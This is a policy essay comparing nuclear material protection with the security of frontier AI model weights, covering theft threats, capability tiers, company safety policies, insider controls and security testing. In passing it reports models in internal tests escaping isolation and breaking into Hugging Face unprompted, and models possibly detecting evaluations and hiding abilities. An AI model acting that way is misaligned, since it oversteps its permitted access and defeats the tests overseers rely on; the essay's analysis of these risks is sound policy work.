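There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Lohn names none, and Google's threat analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by government-backed hackers in 2025. When leading weights have leaked, the known source was someone who already had access. RAND counts one such leak, arguably two. In the first, Meta gave its original Llama model to selected researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. The second involved a model from the French company Mistral, which blamed an employee of one of its customers.

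The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a careful spy would not reveal the theft. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at an AI company dismissed the danger because no model resembling the company's own had appeared in China. The newspaper got the story third-hand, through Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. The reasoning is poor regardless of who used it, because a government that had stolen a model for its hackers would have no reason to submit it to public rankings.

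A later report by Harris and a colleague warned that today's leading data centres are vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and that those under construction probably are too. Harris says in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that some sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard. These warnings are evidence that a theft could happen, but not that one has.

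The companies are spending money to counter the threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article from November, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. The incidents that prompted these measures include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join.

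### The security ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

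Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. In the November *Financial Times* article, OpenAI said it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't see how well a company's alarms or access controls work. The objection matters more for SL3 than for the higher levels. The companies might therefore deserve a full SL3 rating, but nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests that it has reached SL4. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August risk report again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack from its scope, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

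Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the American government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

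AI companies have no design basis threat, so each one chooses which attackers to plan for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, criticizes letting companies decide how much protection is enough and calls for the government to define the hazards, as it does for nuclear materials. The gap is most obvious with state attackers. The American government excused reactor operators from defending against enemy states but kept that job for its own forces, whereas nobody has clearly taken on the job when an AI company declares state attackers out of scope.

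The ratings came out the same week that the National Security Agency warned, on December 2, that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the cryptography now in use. The warning made a break-in look more damaging, because a spy inside one of those companies might find the discoveries as well as the model that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are speeding up safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* (2026).

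### Why weaker thieves may do more harm

States are the most capable thieves of model weights, but not necessarily the most dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a public release of weights, which would put them in terrorists' hands, could be worse than theft by a rival power. A rival government has cities and an economy to lose, so the threat of retaliation discourages it from using a stolen model for a biological attack. A terrorist group may have nothing comparable to lose. A government would also want to keep its copy secret, whereas any attacker could download weights from a public website.

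This argument holds best for pathogens and other means of mass killing. If the main danger is that a rival will gain a military advantage or speed up its own AI research, a state with thousands of chips is clearly the worse thief. State theft also adds to the first danger, because it creates a second copy of the weights that someone else can steal. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology are a precedent, and a stolen model would be much easier to pass on.

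An insider doesn't need a state's resources to release model weights publicly. An employee who believes that AI should be free for everyone, or who wants to embarrass the company, might post the weights without asking for money. The sting operations that caught many uranium thieves would not work against such a person, who isn't looking for a buyer. The Llama and Mistral leaks suggest that this kind of loss is at least as realistic as a state operation, though neither model was considered especially dangerous.

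Outsiders with few resources are also becoming more capable. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a suspected state campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously in 2025, and reports that every class of attacker the company investigated has since adopted the approach. In cases listed by CyberScoop, two Chinese undergraduates ran an automated system that produced more than a dozen potential zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) in one month, and criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group extracted 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 organisations in 34 hours. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI.

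These cases make RAND's classes harder to apply. RAND's 2024 scale defines attackers partly by headcount and budget, but two students with a good model may now do work that once took a team of professionals. A company that meets the 2024 requirements for SL3 might no longer stop every class 3 attacker. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, so it is unclear which side gains more.

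Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The key did not let them download the model, and Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

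Unlike plutonium, a model might also help steal itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that can do this could help an intruder who had gained control of it, or act as an insider on its own.

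### When the partner is the suspected thief

States cooperate on nuclear security largely because they fear the same third parties. A government that helps a neighbour lock up its plutonium also protects itself, because a bomb made from stolen plutonium could go off anywhere. Cooperation on securing model weights works the same way only if the partner is not itself the feared thief.

| Partners | Thief they fear | What happens if they share defences |
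|---|---|---|
| Two allies | A hostile state | Both gain, unless one of them lets the details leak |
| Two rivals | Criminals, terrorists or a smaller state | Both gain, but the details may also help one rival spy on the other |
| Two rivals | Each other | Each detail may help an attack, and each side may profit from the other's weak security |

Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the situation in the last row during the Cold War. Each produced plutonium by the tonne, so neither had much to gain by stealing a few kilograms from the other. The nuclear convention also leaves out military material, so states can join it without discussing the sites they most want to hide. Frontier weights can't easily be divided into military and civilian, because the same model may write software for customers and search for flaws in a rival's networks.

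A government deciding whether to help a rival has to weigh the two kinds of theft against each other. It gains from sharing a defence if

*q* × *L* > *r* × *M* + *V*

where *q* is the reduction in the chance that criminals steal the rival's model, and *L* is the harm to the government if they do. On the other side, *r* is the increase in the chance that the rival steals the government's own model, *M* is the harm from that, and *V* is the value of the spying that better security would prevent. Suppose that a theft by criminals would be three times as harmful as one by the rival, and that sharing makes it two percentage points less likely. If *V* is zero, the government should share unless the rival's own chance of success rises by six points or more.

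If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about terrorists, *L* is large and the case for sharing is strong. But *V* is rarely zero between rivals. The United States would like to know what China's unreleased models can do, just as Lohn thinks China wants to know about Mythos. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Such sabotage would be difficult if both sides had excellent security, so a government that relied on the threat might not want its rival to reach SL5.

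The value of *r* depends on what the partners share. Advice to cut the number of employees who can read the weights is of almost no use to an attacker, and RAND has already published it. A network map or a list of which alarms cover which servers could be very useful to a spy. Cryptographers try to design systems that remain secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, and partners can share a defence of that kind more safely than one that depends on keeping its design secret.

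The suspicion is mutual. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about criminals obtaining such a model, but they might also suspect that an American offer of security advice was a way to learn about China's networks.

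The two governments still share an interest in keeping dangerous weights from criminals and terrorists. They may also both want to keep the weights from some smaller states, though they would disagree about which. North Korea is a possible example. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and its hackers steal from companies in many countries. Beijing might still object to any arrangement aimed openly at a neighbour it supports.

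This common interest covers only models that both sides keep secret, and many of China's best models are open-weight. If Chinese developers began to withhold their most dangerous models, both governments would have weights worth protecting from third parties.

Rivals could cooperate most easily and safely on the measures in SL3, which are not aimed at states. The American and Chinese governments have much less reason to help each other with SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop intelligence services like their own. If the December ratings are right, even the leading American companies have not finished implementing SL3.

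## Grading protection: material categories and capability tiers

Protecting every model against theft by the strongest states would cost more than most models are worth, so an owner needs a rule for deciding how much protection each one gets. Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators have sorted material into categories by type and amount and set a level of protection for each category. AI companies now sort models into tiers by dangerous capability, with stronger security for higher tiers. Both systems match protection to the harm a theft could do, but a model's capabilities are much harder to measure than the amount of nuclear material.

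### The nuclear categories

The IAEA's INFCIRC/225 divides nuclear material into three categories, of which Category I needs the most protection. The table gives the main thresholds for unirradiated material, which the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
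| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category I starts well below the amount needed for a bomb. Its threshold is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. A thief who robbed only Category II stores would therefore have to empty several of them to get enough for a bomb. The material Smirnov stole from Podolsk, which contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, would fall into Category II, although each vial he carried out held only a Category III amount.

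Category III material must stay in an area where the operator controls access. Category II material must be kept inside a further barrier with alarms, guards and few entrances. For Category I, INFCIRC/225 adds an inner area, usually with a vault, which only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter. Transport rules also get stricter from Category III to Category I. Under the 1980 convention, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette, a Category I shipment needs constant escorts in close contact with a response force.

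Fuel that started in Category I or II may drop one category while it is highly radioactive, giving off more than 1 gray an hour one metre away without shielding. At that rate, a thief standing a metre away would take roughly four hours to receive a dose that kills about half of untreated people. Most thieves would stay away, but one willing to die might have time to finish the theft. The IAEA (2024) lists concerns about this idea of "self-protection" among the reasons for the last revision of INFCIRC/225.

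### Classifying a store

Suppose a store holds 1.8 kg of plutonium, which puts it in Category II. It then receives some uranium. The operator weighs the uranium at 4 kg, measures its enrichment as 50%, and records 2 kg of uranium-235, which would also be Category II by itself.

The category of the combined stock depends on the country. In Britain, according to a guide from the Nuclear Institute, operators total each material separately across the whole site, and the site takes the highest category they find. This site would stay in Category II. American rules add the materials together, and a stock is in Category I if

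uranium-235 + 2.5 × (plutonium + uranium-233) ≥ 5 kg

where only uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium counts. Uranium-233 is another bomb material, with the same thresholds as plutonium. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio between the two Category I thresholds, 5 kg and 2 kg. The NRC uses a similar formula, with a factor of 2, for the bottom of Category II. The table shows what happens as the stock changes.

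| Contents of the site | Materials counted separately | American formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 kg of plutonium | II | 4.5 kg: II |
| 1.8 kg of plutonium, 2 kg of uranium-235 | II | 6.5 kg: I |
| 2.1 kg of plutonium, 2 kg of uranium-235 | I | 7.25 kg: I |
| After a move: 0.9 kg of plutonium, 2 kg of uranium-235 | II | 4.25 kg: II |
| The second site: 1.2 kg of plutonium | II | 3 kg: II |

Moving 1.2 kg of plutonium to a second site takes the first site out of Category I, although the owner still has the same amount. This is partly a way around the rules, but a thief would now have to break into both sites to get all the plutonium. Diluting the uranium is a more lasting remedy, because a thief would need centrifuges to reverse it. At an enrichment just under 20%, 2 kg of uranium-235 falls into Category III.

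### Which findings trigger which security

No common table exists for AI models, so the next table sets out the main triggers in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's triggers come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Finding about a model | Security for its weights |
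|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | The company's ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; about SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automates AI research or doubles the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security; about SL4 recommended for the industry |
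| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Security controls, with no RAND level named |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in any of these | Stronger safeguards, which also apply during development |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | About SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI research | About SL3 |
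| Google DeepMind | Fully automates AI research | About SL4 |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a package of measures. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, employees would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to weights, and fake weight files would bait intruders. The package also includes filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI defines Critical cyber ability partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

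Google DeepMind and Anthropic ask for different protection against similar dangers. Google DeepMind calls for about SL2 for a model that helps with biological weapons, while Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop most non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3. In nuclear security, by contrast, a separate 2 kg stock of plutonium is in Category I in both the United States and Europe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, rather than attaching a RAND level to each ability. These must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and the signatory must protect the weights accordingly throughout the model's life. The code also lists security measures, including encryption and a register of every place where the weights are stored. Companies sign it voluntarily to show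 that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company's practices fit the code and Californian law, has its own risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Tightened, loosened and missed

Anthropic has loosened its central commitment, which in earlier versions of its policy was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends about SL4 security across the industry for models that could replace rare weapons experts, but promises only ASL-3 or better for its own. If it clearly leads with a model that has crossed its automated-research threshold, it will delay development until it has a strong case for safety.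 If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them. Otherwise it leaves the decision open.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. That worry is reasonable for AI development as a whole, but it applies less well to theft. If Anthropic has the best model, its theft would do just as much harm even if a rival's security were poor. The argument is stronger where strict security would slow Anthropic so much that a careless rival took the lead and the rival's weights became the ones worth stealing.

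In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop by excluding all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from tricking a model into answering. Later that month it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

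Other changes went the opposite way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared the measures while its best model did not yet need them. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in late November the company delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to ensure it meets safety standards. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

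Anthropic has also failed to follow its own rules. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A later failure was more serious. The Next Web reports that the filters against biological weapons, part of the ASL-3 package, did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. This did not make the weights easier to steal, but it shows that a company can assign a model to the right tier and still fail to apply the protections that tier requires.

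On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, under its framework, in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened encryption and other protection of the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). This was the first time it had rated a model Critical, and it released Astra two days later.

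OpenAI acted while the result was still uncertain, which counts in favour of the framework. But the company had to settle many details late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company was rewriting the framework again because it no longer suited the models it was building.

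### Weighing material and testing models

A nuclear operator determines the category of material by weighing it and measuring its isotopes. If the measurement is accurate to 1%, only a stock within about 1% of a threshold can end up in the wrong category. Errors in testing an AI model can be much larger, because testers may miss a capability altogether.

A test can show that a model has an ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. The testers may have used poor prompts or tools, and a thief could later train the model to do better. The model might also recognise the test and hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities and notice tests more often than it believes.

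Tests also stop distinguishing between models once one gets nearly everything right, because a more capable model can't score much higher. A commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research. Anthropic had already written in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it liked.

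Misjudging a model's capabilities has already led to inadequate protection. Constantin reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Suppose testers think beforehand that a new model has a 20% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold, and their tests catch 80% of the models that do, with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

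(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 4.8%

or about one in 21. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate, which is itself part of the problem. A store manager who thought there was a one-in-21 chance that a can held 8 kg of plutonium would not treat it as empty.

Nuclear material is not always easy to measure either. Weighing a spent fuel assembly doesn't show how much plutonium it contains, so operators calculate the amount from the reactor's records. INFCIRC/225 avoids this difficulty for ordinary spent fuel by recommending Category II whatever the plutonium content, although states may choose differently. Canada, for example, grades such fuel by its plutonium content under Justice Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006).

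### One copy, for a limited time

Larger quantities of nuclear material fall into stricter protection categories, but a thief needs only one complete copy of a model. Capability tiers therefore don't need thresholds in kilograms or a formula for adding stocks together. Owners can split a file so that no server holds all of it, much as the plutonium owner used two sites, but they have to bring all the parts together to run the model.

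The US Department of Energy's rules for the weapons complex are a closer precedent. They put an assembled nuclear weapon in Category I regardless of its mass, because a thief who takes one doesn't need to accumulate anything more. In this respect, model weights are more like an assembled weapon than a can of fissile powder.

A can of plutonium keeps its category over any practical planning period. Spent research-reactor fuel may even move into a stricter category as it cools, because it can lose the reduction allowed for high radioactivity. A model's tier could fall within months, once anyone can download an equally capable model. The EU code already exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights.

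The exemption makes sense for theft, as long as the comparison covers each dangerous ability separately. But it also lets the least cautious developer lower everyone else's obligations by publishing its weights, whereas no state would stop guarding its plutonium because a neighbour had lost some.

Anthropic allows for something similar when it argues that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, and the company must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. This is a useful check, but everyone who applies it has a formal role at Anthropic.

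### Who sets the thresholds

States negotiated the nuclear thresholds, and the 1980 convention already put 2 kg of plutonium in Category I. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, dates the first IAEA recommendations on physical protection to 1972 and lists five revisions of INFCIRC/225 since 1975. Governments can adapt the categories, as Britain and the United States do with their own ways of counting, but a plant manager can't raise a threshold to keep a delivery from crossing it.

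AI companies can do the equivalent. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them.

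Companies may have good reasons to revise their thresholds often. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research partly because it had found the idea hard to turn into a measurable rule, and a treaty that adopted an early version would have locked in its mistakes. The companies also know much more about their models than any government did in 2023. But a company that sets its own threshold is under the most pressure to change it when a valuable model is about to cross it. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

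### Protection before the tests are finished

One objection to capability tiers is that test results come too late. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and a late copy may be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Testing then takes more time, and further training can add new abilities. If security depends on test results, the weights are least protected just before anyone knows what they can do, which is also when a theft would give the longest lead.

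The companies partly accept this. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stronger protection unless the company had established that the model was far enough below a threshold, so an unclear result meant stronger protection. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but this helps only after someone suspects that a model is Critical. OpenAI began to suspect this of Astra because of evaluations over a few days in August, when the weights already existed.

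Nuclear practice avoids this gap by setting the category in advance. A plant that will separate plutonium needs Category I protection before it produces the first kilogram. The operator can plan for this because the chemistry is predictable. New AI abilities are less predictable, but a developer knows beforehand whether a training run will be larger than any it has done before.

Developers could therefore treat an untested model as INFCIRC/225 treats ordinary spent fuel, by giving it a default category based on where it came from. A very large training run would start with the protection for the highest tier its developer could not confidently rule out. Tests could lower the tier later, and so could the release of an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities. Some large models would get more protection than they needed, but only until testing was complete.

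Computing power can be measured almost as objectively as plutonium, but a fixed limit on it would go out of date. Anthropic (2026) warns in a June policy proposal that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within two years to cover models with the same abilities. Fine-tuning needs a separate rule, because a small amount of extra training can make an existing model more dangerous.

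The default would also burden companies that have not yet built the security it calls for. Anthropic recommends about SL4 for its two most demanding weight-security tiers, but the December ratings put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. A developer in that position could wait, train a smaller model, or proceed and accept the risk. The wait is shorter if security work starts before the training run, as it did when Anthropic prepared ASL-3 for a model it had not yet released.

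## Insider controls, realistic testing and binding regulation

A category or tier sets how much protection something should get, but doesn't ensure that the protection works. To make sure it does, nuclear sites stop staff from working alone, compare their guards' response time with the time a thief would need, stage mock attacks and answer to a regulator that can shut them down. None of these practices depends on the guarded object being radioactive or impossible to copy, so AI companies can adopt them more easily than material accountancy.

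### A second person

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most sensitive nuclear material. Both people must be authorised and know the work well enough to recognise when the other does something wrong.

Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal. If pairs form at random, both members are thieves in one pair in a million. But a lone thief can also succeed if the partner isn't paying attention. If partners miss 30% of thefts, a given worker has a 3 in 10,000 chance of being a thief and getting away with it, which is 300 times the chance of pairing two thieves. With these invented numbers, inattention is a much bigger danger than conspiracy, although a determined thief might recruit a partner.

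Reliability programmes are meant to keep unsuitable people out of such jobs. The US Department of Energy (DOE) requires staff with access to weapons or large amounts of bomb material to hold a high-level clearance and undergo medical and psychological assessments, random drug and alcohol tests, and a yearly review. Supervisors and colleagues are supposed to report worrying behaviour. Commercial plants have similar checks, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists only three faults from 24 inspections of these checks in 2025.

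Camp says a two-person rule would probably have exposed or prevented Smirnov's thefts at Podolsk. Screening has a more mixed record. Camp notes that Rodney Wilkinson, an insider at South Africa's Koeberg power station, delayed its opening by 18 months by sabotaging it. In 2014 someone inside Belgium's Doel plant drained the oil from a turbine, shutting down a reactor for months. Investigators spent years on the case without identifying the culprit, but they found that a former contractor with a security clearance for the plant had gone to fight in Syria.

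By May 2025, Anthropic had carried out its plan to require a colleague's approval for temporary access to weights, its equivalent of the two-person rule. Employees seeking access must also use a physical security key and give a reason. A hacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

The second person has a weaker role here than at a nuclear site. A partner in a plutonium workshop watches the whole job, while a colleague who approves a request may then go back to other work. To match that protection, a company would have to approve specific operations and either record the session or have the colleague follow it live. Reviewers are also likely to stop paying attention when they approve dozens of similar requests, because the work is dull. Anthropic uses Claude, which doesn't get bored, to help review routine code changes, but this means Claude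 helps guard the systems that hold its own weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recognises that AI systems can be insiders too. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. For models that automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind even a company's chief executive.

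The only insiders Anthropic's security standard covers are "basic" ones, who have no access to the systems that process weights and cannot request it. The standard excludes the insiders for whom two-party control matters most. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical commentary, points out that the standard still covers corporate espionage teams. Such a team could bribe an excluded insider, so it is hard to see how a company could stop the team without also controlling the insider.

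### Vetting AI researchers

AI companies would find it harder than nuclear sites to run a full reliability programme. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), suggests several ways the American government could help. It could give researchers in sensitive jobs full security clearances, but these are open only to US citizens, and the field relies heavily on researchers born abroad. The government could instead do part of the usual investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, and let the company decide whom to hire. That might work for foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. A cheaper option is to check names against security databases and return a pass or fail. Such checks at chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

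Each option for screening employees has legal and practical drawbacks. California, where many AI companies are based, forbids employers to ask about criminal history on a first job application. The agency that investigates people for security clearances already has a large backlog. Databases contain outdated entries, which could lead to innocent people losing their jobs. A search for spies and terrorists may also miss an employee who is careless or short of money.

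The burden depends on how many people a company has to vet. RAND's proposed access limits for SL3 add up to 170 people. A company could investigate that group thoroughly and apply ordinary checks to everyone else. Denying even a few excellent researchers access to the weights would hurt, but they could still work through an interface that doesn't reveal them.

### Catching the thief in time

A nuclear site surrounds its material with several barriers because no single barrier is reliable. An alarm helps only if it leaves the guards enough time to respond. The table gives an invented example.

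| Barrier | Chance that its alarm detects the thief | Time before the thief gets away |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 70% | 9 minutes |
| Inner fence | 80% | 8 minutes |
| Vault door | 99% | 4 minutes |

If the guards need five minutes to respond, the excellent alarm on the vault door sounds too late, and only the fences can alert them in time. The thief passes both fences unnoticed 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time, so the guards have a 94% chance of a timely warning. If they need eight and a half minutes, only the outer fence can alert them in time, and the chance falls to 70%. If they need five minutes but ignore half of all alarms, the chance is 61%. A slow response can therefore weaken a site's security more than better sensors strengthen it.

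The same test works for an AI company. Anthropic describes possible attacks that start with a break-in, progress to gaining wider permissions, and end with moving the data out. An alarm at an early stage leaves the most time to respond, and an egress limit lengthens the last stage. Software can cut a connection within seconds, faster than a guard could reach a thief. However, cutting off a busy service by mistake is expensive, so staff may hesitate while they work out whether an alarm is real. Nuclear guards can also chase a thief who has left the building, but an AI company has no equivalent way to recover a file once a full copy has left its network.

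### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12, a uranium site in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores most of America's highly enriched uranium, defaced it and hammered on its wall. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how nearly every layer of protection failed.

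The alarms worked, but the guards did not respond properly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though they were in the picture. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, says that a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. The guard took a phone call in the patrol car and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

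A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another security feature would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone, but it wasn't working either. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because staff tested only whether the device was sending a signal. When equipment failed, the site relied on officers to check in person. A senior official thought that overuse of these checks, together with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

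Federal supervisors received a daily list of faulty equipment but believed they could no longer make the contractor repair it. One had been told to judge whether the contractor accomplished the mission, not how it did so. The official ratings relied on contractors' self-assessments, and senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the better sites. After the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the test and its answers had leaked. An inspector had found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before the test.

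The activists never got inside the building, and thieves might not have been able to break through its walls. But the guards could not have known at first that the intruders only wanted to protest.

The nuclear industry calls what was missing security culture, the habits that lead people to take threats seriously, report faults and act on alarms. An AI company's closest equivalent to a broken camera is a security exception that someone granted to meet a deadline and nobody removed. In 2025 Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the improvements it still had to make. In a similar failure, the company had biological filters, but they did not run on contractors' traffic for nearly a year.

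AI companies also have a strong reason to put up with such gaps. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who described frontier developers as lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. Anthropic said 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks in 2025, just above the 5% minimum its standard anticipated. That is a sizeable commitment, but Y-12 also had a large budget, and neither figure shows whether people act on alarms.

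### Mock attacks and penetration tests

Every three years, the NRC holds a force-on-force inspection, in which a trained team stages a mock attack, at each American nuclear power plant and each fuel plant with Category I material. Inspectors first walk around the site and play out attacks on a model of it. They then design attacks on its weakest points with help from active-duty special forces personnel. The attackers try to reach vital equipment or steal nuclear material, and electronic devices simulate gunfire. A second team of guards protects the plant from real threats during the exercise.

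In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections. It describes these exercises as the most realistic test short of a real attack. It rated the guards' performance effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one, where the attackers would have destroyed some but not all of the equipment they were targeting. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises. The NRC classed all of the resulting findings as having very low security significance, which is a mild label for failures in such a realistic test.

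The results probably make the guards look better than they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* says that owners received about six weeks' notice of the 2012 tests, partly because they had to provide the extra guards. Tests are also rare. Each site has two every three years, so completing ten takes 15 years. Even then, guards who would lose one attack in four have a 6% chance of winning all ten.

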